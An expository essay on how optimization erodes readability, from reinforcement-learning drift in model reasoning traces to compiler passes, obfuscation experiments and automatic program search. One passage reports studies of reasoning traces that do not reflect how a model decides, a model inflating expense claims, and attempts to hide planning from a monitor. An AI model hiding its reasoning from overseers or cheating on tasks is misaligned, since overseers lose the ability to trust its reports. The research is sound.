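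In our example, we can solve the equation exactly if we treat all wrong answers as one output. Plain traces outnumber terse ones by 100 to 1 at the start, and by about 590 to 1 once accuracy has risen from 20% to 90%. This shift helps readers, but a model that started out terse would have shifted just as far toward terse traces. The calculation also assumes that the probability of each kind of trace can be adjusted separately, whereas in a real network a change that makes one text more probable affects many others.

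Real training works from samples, so chance affects which traces are reinforced. A terse trace with a probability of 0.2% has a 3% chance of appearing among 16 samples. If it doesn't appear, it gets no reinforcement and loses probability to the traces that do. If it does appear, it gets the same score as any other correct trace and gains more probability than it would on average. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) tests this effect in a toy model with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When one correct output started with a modest lead (41% of the correct total, against 32% and 27%), it came to dominate in all five runs. When all three started equal, one still came to dominate in every run, but which one depended on chance. The first output won three runs and the other two won one each.

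Sampling causes a similar bias even with a KL penalty. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* that training can reward only the correct traces the model happened to sample, so the more common correct traces are more likely to gain probability.

An odd wording can take over by chance. If two wordings work equally well, and we ignore the advantage of the more common one, random sampling leaves each wording's expected share unchanged. So if one eventually takes over completely, a wording that starts at 1% must do so in 1% of runs. The advantage of the more common wording lowers this figure. But a long trace involves many choices of wording, so a few odd ones may take hold even though any particular one probably won't, and nothing in the reward would correct them afterwards.

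This drift slows as the model improves. When all sampled answers to a question are correct, each has a score of zero, and a pure outcome reward produces no update. The drift continues as long as the trainers supply questions that the model sometimes gets wrong.

### Why a model may stay near its start anyway

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that even without the penalty, on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own samples, keeps the model close to where it began. The model can only learn from text that it has some chance of writing. Supervised training, in which a model imitates text from elsewhere, can move it much further from that starting point.

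They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. Its scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as it learned each new task, while supervised training reached similar gains only by damaging old skills. To find the cause, they compared four methods on the science questions. The two that trained on the model's own samples changed the model less than the two that used outside text, whether or not the method also made wrong answers less likely. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes reduced forgetting to the model's own samples, and finds that supervised training forgets much less when the model generates new training text at every pass through the data.

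*RL's Razor* also proves that, under certain conditions, training with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully correct model closest to the starting point. In our example, that would be the filtered reference, with its ratio of 100 to 1. The gradient equation gave 590 to 1 because it describes a different training process. The theorem assumes that each step filters the current outputs for correctness and then fits the model completely to what is left, which preserves the ratios between correct outputs. Small gradient steps on a softmax model change those ratios. The more common form keeps its lead in both calculations, and the gradient steps widen it.

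These experiments are indirect evidence about readability. Shenfeld and colleagues measured benchmark scores and divergence from the original model, but a model could keep its old scores and still change how it words its reasoning. They also note that nobody has tested the pattern on the largest models. Finally, a penalty toward a fixed reference keeps pulling the model back however long training lasts, whereas on-policy sampling only keeps each step short, so the model can still move far from where it started over many steps.

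Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning changes a model's internal weights 10 to 100 times less than supervised training does. However, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the weight change is a poor guide to how much a model forgets, and it may be just as poor a guide to how much the model's wording changes.

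### Useless phrases in successful traces

An outcome reward gives every phrase in a successful trace the same credit, including phrases that contributed nothing. In the earlier example of 16 sampled answers, the 4 right ones score +1.7 each and the 12 wrong ones -0.6 each. A useless phrase that appears in one right answer and three wrong ones has a total of about zero. If by chance it appears in two right and two wrong answers, its total is about +2.3, and training makes it more probable. Over many questions these chance differences tend to average out, but a phrase can also accompany success systematically without causing it.

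The online essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* builds on this. It argues that many passages in reasoning traces are leftovers from training, like vestigial organs in animals. The passages accompanied high reward at some stage, and nothing has removed them since. Its main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, in which researchers trained the model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to approve or reject loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. Early in training, the model happens to approve some Canadians for reasons unrelated to nationality. The reward reinforces both the approval and the irrelevant reasoning before it. Later the model learns to go straight from the applicant's nationality to the answer, in a single pass through the network. It no longer needs the written reasoning but keeps producing it because the reward doesn't penalize it.

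If so, the trained model should do nearly as well without its reasoning. Andy Arditi, one of the researchers behind the loan experiment, tested this by forcing the model to begin with its recommendation. The model followed the hidden rule in 99.5% of cases with its usual trace and 73.6% without one, or 81.3% when the instructions no longer asked for reasoning. Arditi concludes that the trace is mostly vestigial and attributes the remaining loss to the unfamiliar format. That explanation is plausible, but the test does not rule out that the trace helped in about a fifth of cases. The 73.6% is also hard to judge because Arditi doesn't report how often an untrained model would agree with the rule by chance.

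Another result from the loan experiments fits the argument better. The researchers varied the hidden rule and checked how often the model mentioned the relevant attribute. After training, the model tended to mention it more if doing so had gone along with correct answers before training, and less if it had gone along with wrong ones. For instance, a rule that approves only applicants with a negative net income runs against common sense, so a model that brings up income will usually draw the wrong conclusion from it. Training therefore favours traces about something else.

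One reader of the essay doubted that useless text would survive a strong length penalty, at least on familiar tasks with a pure outcome reward. The essay's author agreed that the penalty would probably remove such text but feared that it would also encourage the model to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. The author added that in the loan task, a length penalty would probably eliminate the trace entirely.

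Another commenter pointed out that a model can't solve a hard problem, such as a twenty-line proof, in a single pass. The author replied that a model might manage five lines' worth of reasoning per pass and still write out all twenty. Nobody in the discussion tested this. A third commenter reported an experiment with expense claims in which the model inflated the amounts even after the experimenter deleted its innocent-looking trace. The same commenter had failed to build a task in which the model needed its trace to plan the cheating and still hid the plan from a monitor. The evidence for vestigial reasoning therefore comes from tasks easy enough to do without reasoning.

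### Five predictions

These arguments lead to predictions that experiments can check:

1. **Drift grows when nothing anchors the text.** Long training runs without a penalty toward a fixed reference model should change the wording of traces more than short runs or anchored ones.
2. **Length costs produce compression.** When trainers charge for tokens, traces should lose words that help a reader, and lose more of them when the KL penalty is weak.
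3. **A readable starting point persists.** Under the same outcome reward, a model that starts with readable traces should stay more readable than one that starts with unreadable traces. Any drift should be gradual.
4. **Graded final answers stay readable while ungraded traces change.** If people or an AI judge score the answer for clarity and nobody scores the trace, the two should grow apart in style. This could fail if the habits that training builds into the answer carry over to the trace, since the same network writes both.
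5. **Some unreadable text does no work.** On some tasks, deleting or replacing the strange passages should leave accuracy unchanged. If accuracy always falls, the vestigial account is wrong about them.

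## Compilers and obfuscators: what they remove and what readers lose

Compilers routinely turn readable source code into a form that is still correct but hard to read. Red Hat's *Possible issues with debugging and inspecting compiler optimized binaries* (2020) describes source code as "just a specification for computations". A compiler has to preserve what the program visibly does, such as its output, but it may change any step in between. Because the source code is still available, researchers can measure what the compiled version has lost.

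### One function, step by step

Suppose a program works out the cost of a floor with four layers of material, each with its own price per square metre:

```
int area(int width, int length) {
    return width * length;
}

int floor_cost(int width, int length, int price[4]) {
    int edge = 2 * (width + length);
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < 4; i++)
        total = total + price[i] * area(width, length);
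    return total;
}
```

For a floor of 3 by 4 metres and prices of 5, 2, 1 and 2, the answer is 120. An optimizing compiler rewrites this code in many small steps, called passes. Their order varies, but a typical sequence starts with inlining, which replaces the call to `area` with the function's body and saves a jump to the function and back. The loop now contains `price[i] * (width * length)`. Readers lose the word "area", which explained what the product meant, and the boundary around a piece of code they could understand on its own.

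The compiler then removes dead and repeated work. Nothing uses `edge`, so it goes. The product of width and length is the same every time round the loop, so the compiler calculates it once, beforehand:

```
t = width * length
total = 0
for i = 0 to 3:  total = total + price[i] * t
```

Deleting `edge` makes the function shorter and arguably clearer, although a colleague might have inferred from the line that somebody planned to add skirting boards. Moving the product more clearly hurts readability, because the calculation no longer appears where the programmer used it.

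Since the loop always runs four times, the compiler can write out four copies of its body and drop the counter `i`, an optimization called loop unrolling. The reader now has to compare four similar lines to notice that they repeat one action, which the loop in the source code made explicit.

Next, the compiler reorders the instructions. Fetching a number from memory can take longer than multiplying, so the compiler moves fetches earlier so that the processor can do other work while it waits. Programmers tend to put related operations next to each other, but after this pass neighbouring instructions may be unrelated.

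Finally, the compiler assigns each value to a register. There are only a few registers, so values take turns. One possible result for a 64-bit Intel processor is:

```
mov   eax, [rdx]
mov   ecx, [rdx+4]
imul  edi, esi
mov   esi, [rdx+8]
mov   edx, [rdx+12]
imul  eax, edi
imul  ecx, edi
imul  esi, edi
imul  edx, edi
add   eax, ecx
add   esi, edx
add   eax, esi
ret
```

At the start, `edi` holds the width, `esi` the length and `rdx` the memory address of the price list. Square brackets mean "fetch from this address", and each price takes four bytes. The instruction `imul` multiplies its first register by its second. The answer, still 120, ends up in `eax`.

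The compiled code has no variable names, and the register names don't replace them because each register holds different values at different times. `edi` holds the width for two instructions and the area after that. `esi` holds the length, then the third price, then the cost of the third layer, and finally the combined cost of the third and fourth layers. In the source code, `length` keeps the same meaning throughout the function. The manual for GCC, a widely used compiler, says in *Options for Debugging Your Program* that "some variables you declared may not exist at all".

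### Dividing by ten without a division

Compilers can also make a single operation unrecognizable. Division is slow on most processors, so when a program divides an unsigned 32-bit number (a whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295) by 10, compilers commonly multiply it by the hexadecimal constant `0xCCCCCCCD` and shift the result right by 35 bits. The shift divides by $2^{35}$ and drops the fraction.

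In decimal, the constant is $M = 3{,}435{,}973{,}837$, which is $2^{35}/10$ rounded up to a whole number. More exactly, $M = (2^{35} + 2)/10$, so

$$\frac{x \cdot M}{2^{35}} = \frac{x}{10} + \frac{x}{5 \cdot 2^{35}}.$$

The second term is an error, which is always less than 1/40 because $x$ is less than $2^{32}$. The fractional part of $x/10$ is at most 9/10, so an error would have to reach 1/10 to push the result up to the next whole number. Dropping the fraction therefore gives the right answer for every possible input.

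For $x = 1234$, the product is 4,239,991,714,858. Dividing that by $2^{35}$ (34,359,738,368) gives slightly more than 123.4, and the shift drops the fraction, leaving 123.

Someone who reads `x / 10` in a program that prints numbers will quickly guess that it removes the last digit. The compiled version contains neither a division nor a 10. Experienced reverse engineers, who work out what software does from its machine code, recognise the constant used instead, much as Massalin learned to recognise the idioms in superoptimized code. Other readers have to work out the arithmetic above themselves.

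### What a debugger can still find

Programmers look for mistakes with a debugger, which pauses a running program and shows the current source line and the values of its variables. The debugger relies on debug information, tables the compiler produces to link machine instructions to source lines and variables. The processor ignores these tables, but researchers can use them to count how much of the original structure a person can still find, although a count of lines and variables is only an indirect measure of understanding.

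John Hennessy described the conflict between optimization and debugging in 1982. According to *A Further Note on Hennessy's "Symbolic Debugging of Optimized Code"* (1992), he proposed algorithms that detect when a debugger would show a misleading value and can sometimes recover the value the programmer expects. By 1992, compilers had changed so much that some of his assumptions needed revision.

Recent studies put numbers on the loss. Assaiante and Di Luna (2022), in *Where Did My Variable Go*, used two measures, both relative to the same program compiled without optimization. Line coverage is the share of source lines at which the debugger can stop. Availability of variables is the share of variables whose values it can show at those lines. In 5,000 machine-generated test programs, GCC's lightest ordinary optimization level, called O1, kept about 86% of the variables available. Assaiante,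 Di Biasio and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Threading the Needle of Debuggable Optimized Binaries*, later showed that generated programs give different figures from real software and switched to real programs. Some of the team reported new results for the compiler clang in a forum post, *Constructing Debug-Friendly Optimization Pipelines from Individual Pass Evaluation*:

| Optimization level | Lines still reachable | Variables available at those lines | Product of the two |
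|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | 64% | 81% | 0.51 |
| O2 | 61% | 78% | 0.48 |

By the combined measure, optimization removes about half of what a programmer could inspect in the unoptimized program, and most of that loss happens at O1.

The same team switched off one pass at a time to see which worsened the combined measure most. Inlining had the largest effect at every level. Without it, the measure improved by 10.6% at O1 and by 12.8% at O3, the most aggressive level tested. The team attributes much of this to an indirect effect, because inlining gives later passes more to optimize. In the floor example, the multiplication was inside `area` before inlining, so a compiler analyzing only the loop could not detect that it did the same calculation four times.

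Some of the loss is an oversight. Assaiante and Di Luna found a loop in which a variable `j` was always 0, so GCC replaced a calculation involving `j` with its result. GCC could have recorded the value of `j` in the debug information without slowing the program, but it didn't. When the researchers moved the assignment in front of the loop, GCC produced the same instructions and the value of `j` became visible. They reported 38 such problems in compilers and debuggers, and developers had confirmed 24 by the time the paper came out. The earlier *Who is Debugging the Debuggers* (2020) compared debugger sessions of optimized and unoptimized programs and found 34 new bugs.

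Stinnett and Kell (2024), in *Accurate Coverage Metrics for Compiler-Generated Debugging Information*, distinguish a variable that is no longer stored but can still be calculated from one that can't be recovered. If a program sets `b = x + 2` and then reuses the storage of `x`, a debugger can still calculate `x` as `b - 2`. Once `b` is gone too, it can't. In the floor example, the third instruction overwrites the width. For one more instruction, a debugger could usually recover the width by dividing the area by the length. Then the third price overwrites the length, and neither measurement can be calculated from the registers.

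Stinnett and Kell also measured the version-control program Git. For each variable, they took the lines where it has a value and calculated the share where a debugger can show that value. Any optimization lowered this share markedly, even in a build that did little more than move variables from memory into registers. In a talk the same year, they showed a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to some limit. The debug information gives the running total as 0 at the beginning and then has no entry for most of the loop, although the total is always in one register or another.

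Kell and Stinnett argue in *Source-Level Debugging of Compiler-Optimised Code* that a program can be both fully optimized and fully debuggable if the tools save, on demand, the values that the program would otherwise discard. This would let programmers debug in terms of the source code again, but the machine instructions would be as hard to read as before.

Debug information can also be wrong, like the stale comments mentioned earlier. In one case that Stinnett and Kell studied, clang had removed an unneeded fetch from memory and recorded the value's address in the debug information. The program later wrote something else to that address, so the debugger would have shown the new value as if it were the old one. The developers deleted the entry because they considered wrong information worse than none.

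### Turning machine code back into source code

People who buy software usually get neither the source code nor the debug information. A decompiler tries to reconstruct source code from the machine code alone. It can't recover deleted names, but it can look for loops, function calls and sensible variables.

One line of research trains language models for this job. *LLM4Decompile* (2024) describes a series of models that translate machine code into the programming language C. Its main measure is re-executability, the share of decompiled functions that run and pass the tests for the original. *Decompile-Bench* (2025) gives results for one of these models on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP:

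| Optimization level | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None (O0) | 26.2% | 29.2% |
| O1 | 12.8% | 17.0% |
| O2 | 14.0% | 17.9% |
| O3 | 13.4% | 18.1% |

The problems are the same in every row and the compiled programs do the same thing, so the model's higher failure rate comes from the different form of the instructions. Nearly all of the drop in its success rate comes with the first level of optimization, as in the debugging figures for clang.

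Training the model further on more suitable data, a tenth of the researchers' collection of real-world functions, raised its average on MBPP from 20.5% to 24.9%. GPT-4.1-mini, a general model not specially trained in decompilation, came close to the specialised one with 19.9%. Much stronger general models have appeared since these tests in May 2025, so the gap between the rows is more informative than the absolute figures.

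*Decompile-Bench* also includes an automatic readability index. The conventional decompilers Ghidra and IDA scored about 40, and decompilers based on language models scored about 80, even though the two groups had comparable re-executability, meaning that they recovered a program's behaviour about equally often.

But readable output can mislead. When a language model names a variable `width`, the name is a guess based on how the code uses the value, because the compiler deleted the original. A reader may trust a wrong guess. *LLM4Decompile* mentions output that "seemed correct but failed to retain the original program semantics".

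### Obfuscators use many of the same steps

Compilers make programs less readable as a side effect, whereas obfuscators do it on purpose. *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (Collberg, Thomborson and Low, 1997) describes the methods then available and proposes a way to compare them. Its example is a small developer, Alice, who sells a program written in Java, and a rival, Bob, who wants to copy the program's key algorithms. Compiled Java keeps nearly all the information in the source code, including names, so Bob can decompile it easily. Alice therefore obfuscates the program before she ships it. The new version may be slower or larger, but users must not notice any other difference.

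Collberg and colleagues rate each transformation on three scales:

- **Potency** is how much harder the program becomes for a person to understand. If $E(P)$ is some measure of the complexity of the original and $E(P')$ that of the rewritten version, the potency is $E(P')/E(P) - 1$. For example, if $E$ counts the conditions in a program and their number goes from 10 to 15, the potency is 0.5. In practice they settle for low, medium and high.
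- **Resilience** is how well the change withstands an automatic tool that tries to undo it. It combines the work of writing such a tool with the time and memory the tool needs to run. The top grade, "one-way", is for changes that delete information, because no tool can bring it back.
- **Cost** is the extra time or memory the program needs, from "free" (at most a fixed amount) to "dear" (exponentially more).

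Many of the entries in their catalogue are things that compilers do anyway:

| Transformation | Do compilers do it too? | Potency | Resilience | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove comments | Yes | High | One-way | Free |
| Scramble names | Yes: machine code has no need of variable names | Medium | One-way | Free |
| Inline a function | Yes | Medium | One-way | Free |
| Reorder statements | Yes | Low | One-way | Free |
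| Unroll a loop | Yes | Low | Weak | Cheap |
| Split work into parallel strands | Yes, for speed | High | Strong | Costly |
| Cut out a run of statements as a new function | Sometimes, to save space | Medium | Strong | Free |
| Translate code for an invented machine and include an interpreter | No | High | Strong | Costly |

The one-way changes are all free, because they delete or rearrange things that the machine doesn't need.

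Obfuscators and compilers part ways when it comes to useless code. A compiler removes it, while an obfuscator puts it in. Collberg and colleagues point out that a condition such as `5 == 2` would fool nobody for long, since any tool can see that it is false. They therefore recommend opaque predicates, conditions whose outcome the obfuscator knows but that are hard to work out from the code. A simple one turns

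```
while (i < 100)
```

into

```
while (i < 100 && j*j*(j+1)*(j+1) % 4 == 0)
```

The added condition is always true. Either `j` or `j+1` is even, so its square is divisible by 4, and so is the whole product. The loop runs as often as before, but a reader has to work out this proof to be sure of it.

Obfuscators can similarly change how a program stores its data. Instead of a counter `i` that runs from 1 to 999, the program can store $8i + 3$. The loop then starts at 11, goes up in steps of 8 and stops when it reaches 8,003. Wherever the program needs the original counter, it subtracts 3 and divides by 8. Collberg and colleagues concede that ordinary compiler analysis can undo this change.

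The three researchers assigned the grades by judgement and did not test them on readers, and some of the complexity measures behind the grades are unreliable. Collberg and colleagues noticed that flattening a two-dimensional array (a grid of values) into a single list lowers the measured complexity, yet hides why the programmer chose a grid. A later survey, *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (2023), found that the field still had no agreed way to define or measure potency or resilience. *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025) criticises four approaches to defining such criteria and proposes another.

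### Experiments with human readers

In *A family of experiments to assess … source code obfuscation techniques*, Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013) tested two of these methods with 74 students at four universities. The students worked on two Java programs, a car-racing game and a chat client, each with a little over 1,000 lines. One method replaced the names of classes, fields and operations with random ones and left the rest unchanged. The other added opaque predicates and branches of faulty code that never ran, which more than tripled the length of both programs.

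Each student had two questions to answer and two changes to make per program. For the racing game, they had to find the width of the entrance to the refuelling box and the code that counts laps, then let the car take a shortcut through the central island and stop its fuel from running down. They could run the programs and use a debugger. All of them read decompiled code, including those who got the normal names. Three of the five experiments compared obfuscated with clear code. The times are averages over correct solutions only:

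| Students | Version | Questions answered correctly | Minutes | Changes made correctly | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 master's | Clear | 11 of 18 | 7.4 | 15 of 18 | 11.4 |
| | Random names | 8 of 20 | 19.0 | 8 of 20 | 14.8 |
| 22 PhD | Clear | 23 of 38 | 4.8 | 33 of 38 | 4.5 |
| | Random names | 27 of 44 | 12.5 | 24 of 40 | 9.9 |
| 16 master's | Clear | 20 of 32 | 4.2 | 21 of 32 | 5.6 |
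| | Added branches | 19 of 28 | 5.2 | 22 of 28 | 8.6 |

With random names, correct answers took about 2.6 times as long in both groups. The share of failed changes rose from 13% to 40% among the PhD students and from 17% to 60% among the master's students. Changing the names did not change the program's size, structure or behavior.

With the added branches, students took about 50% longer to make a correct change, but they were no more likely to fail. By most of the complexity measures in the 1997 taxonomy, this version should have been the harder one, since it had far more code and conditions. It may have been easier than expected because students could still use the original names to find the relevant part and ignore much of the padding.

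The other two experiments compared the obfuscations directly, and the results were less clear. Thirteen bachelor's students took 33 minutes on average to answer a question correctly with random names and 18 minutes with added branches. Thirteen master's students showed no significant difference. When the bachelor's students tried to change the two versions, only 2 of 38 attempts were correct. The groups were small, and opaque predicates vary in strength, but Ceccato and colleagues could only use a form that decompilers can handle.

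Every student worked in two sessions. Those reading clear code answered questions more efficiently in the second, but those reading obfuscated code hardly improved with practice. The fastest students' times also matter, because a single successful attacker can share the solution with everyone else. In the first experiment, the quickest correct answer to one question about the chat client took 1 minute with clear code and 25 minutes with random names.

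These results measure how much readers lose when names disappear, but they don't show whether a training process would remove names, or whatever serves the same purpose in a reasoning trace. People designed the renaming tool and every compiler pass described above, and they applied the tool to the whole program at once, whereas training on outcomes changes a model gradually.

Changing how a program stores its data can be at least as effective as renaming. Ceccato, Tonella and Tiella (2016), in *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*, tested a method that merges several variables into one. For instance, two 32-bit numbers $X$ and $Y$ fit into a single 64-bit number $2^{32} \cdot Y + X$, and the program does its arithmetic on the combination. Students attacked two C programs with and without this change. Merging the variables cut successful attacks per unit of time to a sixth.

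## Programs and circuits found by automatic search

People designed all the compiler passes and obfuscations described so far. In an automatic search, people supply only a scoring rule and a set of parts, such as machine instructions, and a program looks for combinations that score well.

### Trying every short program

Massalin's superoptimizer started from a short routine and looked for a shorter equivalent in three steps:

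1. The tool generated every possible sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on.
2. It ran each sequence on test inputs and threw out those that gave a wrong answer.
3. A person studied the survivors and worked out whether they were right for every input.

Massalin had not automated the third step, so a person had to understand each result before using it. Massalin also advised programmers to use the tool on small fragments and keep the program's overall logic maintainable.

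The tool could not have handled large programs anyway. It reached sequences of up to 12 instructions, but only by choosing from 10 to 15 kinds of instruction. Bansal and Aiken, in *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers*, a paper from 2006, admitted nearly all of the 300 or so kinds on an Intel x86 processor, and counted the possibilities:

| Instructions in sequence | All sequences | Left after shortcuts |
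|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,453 | 644 |
| 2 | 29 million | 1.2 million |
| 3 | 162 billion | 3.1 billion |

The search program could test about 500,000 sequences per second, so the 3.1 billion would take less than two hours. Without shortcuts, searching all sequences of four instructions would take about 56 years. The most effective shortcut was to treat sequences that differ only in their choice of registers as the same. On a machine with eight registers, an instruction that copies one register to another has 56 versions, and the search needs to try only one.

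Bansal and Aiken wanted a table of replacements that a compiler could look up. They collected short instruction sequences from existing programs and searched for equivalents that were smaller or had a lower estimated running time. Unlike Massalin, they found sequences that passed all their tests and were still wrong. For example, two computed values are rarely equal on random inputs, so a sequence that wrongly assumes they always differ can pass. They therefore gave the sequences that passed to a solver, a program that looks for any starting state in which the original and its replacement behave differently. This check doesn't require anyone to understand why a replacement works, so a rule can enter the table without anybody having read it.

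The search produced about 3,000 rules for size and 2,100 for speed. They made some small array-processing loops 1.7 to 10 times faster than GCC's optimized code, and whole programs 1 to 5% faster.

Many of the rules are easy to explain. To compute $y - x - 1$, GCC subtracted, copied the result and subtracted 1. The search did it in two instructions, by flipping every bit of $x$, which gives $-x - 1$, and then adding $y$. Another rule replaced GCC's code with something both shorter and easier to read. To set a register to zero only if a comparison came out "greater", GCC stored the outcome as 1 or 0, subtracted 1 to get 0 or -1, and combined this with the register using a bitwise AND. The search proposed putting 0 in a spare register and copying it to the original register if the outcome was "greater".

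A reader would not need to learn thousands of rules, because fewer than ten of them accounted for about two thirds of all the replacements in a standard set of test programs.

### Random changes and a cost for every program

Trying every sequence becomes impossible beyond a few instructions, so Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, gave up on exhaustive search. Their tool, STOKE, randomly replaces an instruction, changes one of its inputs, swaps two instructions or deletes one. Each candidate program $R$ has a cost $c(R)$, which combines the number of wrong bits in its output on a set of tests with an estimate of its running time. A theorem prover then checks whether the candidates that pass all the tests are equivalent to the original program.

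If the search ran forever, it would visit each program with probability

$$p(R) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-\beta\, c(R)}.$$

This is the Boltzmann distribution from the discussion of KL penalties, except that $\beta$ multiplies the cost and there is no reference model. Programs with the same cost are equally likely, whether or not a person would write them.

STOKE accepts every change that lowers the cost or leaves it the same, and accepts a change that raises it by $d$ with probability $e^{-\beta d}$. Schkufza and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, which gives an increase of 10 points a 37% chance of being accepted and an increase of 50 points a 0.7% chance. The estimated running time is the sum of the instructions' times, so swapping two instructions that don't affect each other leaves the cost the same. The search can therefore reorder such instructions freely.

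An early version of STOKE started from a compiler's unoptimized output and rarely did better than GCC. Small improvements kept it close to the original algorithm. To reach a different algorithm, it would have had to build the new one alongside the old one, which would have worsened the program's score in the meantime. Schkufza and colleagues added a first phase that starts from random instructions and ignores speed. A second phase then speeds up any correct programs the first phase finds.

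The best-known result is a routine for Montgomery multiplication, which encryption software uses for arithmetic with very large numbers. GCC's version multiplies two 64-bit numbers in halves, as one might split 47 × 83 into 40 × 80, 40 × 3, 7 × 80 and 7 × 3. STOKE's version uses a single processor instruction for the whole multiplication. It has 11 instructions in total, 16 lines fewer than GCC's. It runs 1.6 times as fast as GCC's and slightly faster than a version experts wrote by hand.

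The idea is simple, but the code contains an obstacle for readers. One of the numbers arrives in two 32-bit halves, the upper one in `rcx` and the lower one in `rdx`, and the routine begins by joining them:

```
shl rcx, 32
mov edx, edx
xor rcx, rdx
```

The first line shifts the upper half into position, and the last merges the two halves. The middle line copies `edx`, the lower half of the 64-bit register `rdx`, onto itself, which sets the upper half of `rdx` to zero. A programmer who removed this apparently useless copy would introduce a bug, because leftover bits in `rdx` could corrupt the result. Schkufza and colleagues explain the side effect in one sentence, and a comment in the code could be just as short.

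### Why programs fill up with useless code

The searches described so far penalize length or running time, so useless instructions tend to disappear. Genetic programming often has no such penalty. It keeps a population of programs, scores each one, and produces the next generation by swapping random pieces between the better ones. When the score depends only on what the programs do, they tend to grow over the generations, mostly through code that has no effect. Researchers call this growth bloat.

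In *Fitness Causes Bloat* (1997), William Langdon and Riccardo Poli explained bloat by counting the ways to write the same solution. Suppose five instructions in a fixed order solve a problem, and a sixth kind of instruction does nothing. There is one way to write the solution without useless instructions, 252 ways with five of them, and 53,130 ways with twenty. All these programs score the same. Once improvements become rare, the search mostly finds new programs that do as well as their parents, and most of those are long. They compared runs with and without selection for fitness on a puzzle in which a program steers a simulated ant along a trail of food, and traced the growth in program length to selection.

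Other researchers have suggested that padding protects a program's necessary code. A random change to a program with only five instructions, all of them necessary, will usually break it. If the program also has 15 useless instructions, three out of four changes will hit one of those and do no harm. The padded program scores no higher, but more of its offspring still work.

Swapping pieces may also favour growth directly. A swap can safely remove only a useless stretch, which limits how much it can take out, but the replacement can be any length.

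Unlike chance drift in names, these mechanisms push programs in a particular direction. For example, a score that ignores length can still make programs longer.

### A circuit that nobody fully understands

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, applied a similar search to a real chip, a field-programmable gate array. This type of chip is a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections can be changed by software. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, configured by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

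An engineer would normally use a clock to time the input, but Thompson did not provide one. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The search began with 50 random bit strings. A computer configured the chip with each string, played ten half-second bursts of tone and measured the average output voltage. The score was essentially the difference between the averages for the two tones. The best design passed unchanged to the next generation, and the other 49 designs were mixtures and mutations of the better ones. An earlier score that recorded only whether the output was high or low had failed because it did not reward small improvements.

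After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. Thompson writes that by generation 2,550, its waveforms "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last visible errors disappeared around generation 4,100. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the final circuit needed. Only about half of the cells and wires had any route to the output. A program fixed one cell after another at a constant value, keeping each change if the circuit still worked, until 32 cells remained. The other 68 were a kind of padding, although the fixed grid meant that the circuit could not grow. Thompson suggests that evolution may have favored a small number of working cells because a mutation is less likely to harm a circuit that depends on fewer of them. Padding may protect programs in the same way.

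Some of the 32 cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held their values constant. In one case it failed badly, even though the cell's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A wiring diagram would not show such effects, so it would not be enough to explain the circuit.

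The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked over the temperature range of about 10°C present during its evolution, but made mistakes when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the windows. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population performed almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored full performance. The original circuit did worse on a different chip of the same type.

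Later analysis explained part of the circuit. During each high pulse of the input, the active parts settle into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds and stay there. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, the output reflects how long the pulse lasted. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this.

Thompson's account of ordinary engineering suggests why this circuit is so hard to follow. Engineers divide a system into parts they can understand one at a time and restrict how the parts interact, because they could not otherwise design the system. The evolutionary search tried designs on the real chip, so it did not need these limits.

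Thompson's circuit is an extreme example, but other evolved circuits have also been hard to explain. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) quotes researchers who evolved oscillators and found it "difficult to clarify exactly how these circuits" worked. The article also mentions evolved designs that matched existing patents, so an unrestricted search can find designs engineers already know.

### How people made sense of AlphaDev's routines

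AlphaDev, a system from Google DeepMind, learned to write short sorting routines in machine instructions. It adds one instruction at a time, guided by a neural network that learns from earlier attempts. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, rewarded it for correct output and for either short code or low running time. When the reward favoured short code, the results were:

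| Task | AlphaDev | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 numbers | 17 instructions | 18 |
| Sort 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| Sort 5 numbers | 42 | 46 |
| Sort up to 4 numbers | 37 | 66 |

The routine for three numbers, `a`, `b` and `c`, shows where the saving comes from. The older version works like this:

```
low   = min(b, c)
high  = max(b, c)
m     = min(a, high)
top   = max(a, high)
first = m
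if m >= low:  first = low
else:         m = low
```

The sorted numbers are `first`, `m` and `top`. AlphaDev's version leaves out `first = m`, so the register for `first` still holds `a`. The omission matters only if `m` is smaller than `low`. In that case `m` can't be `high`, so it must be `a`, and the register already holds the right number.

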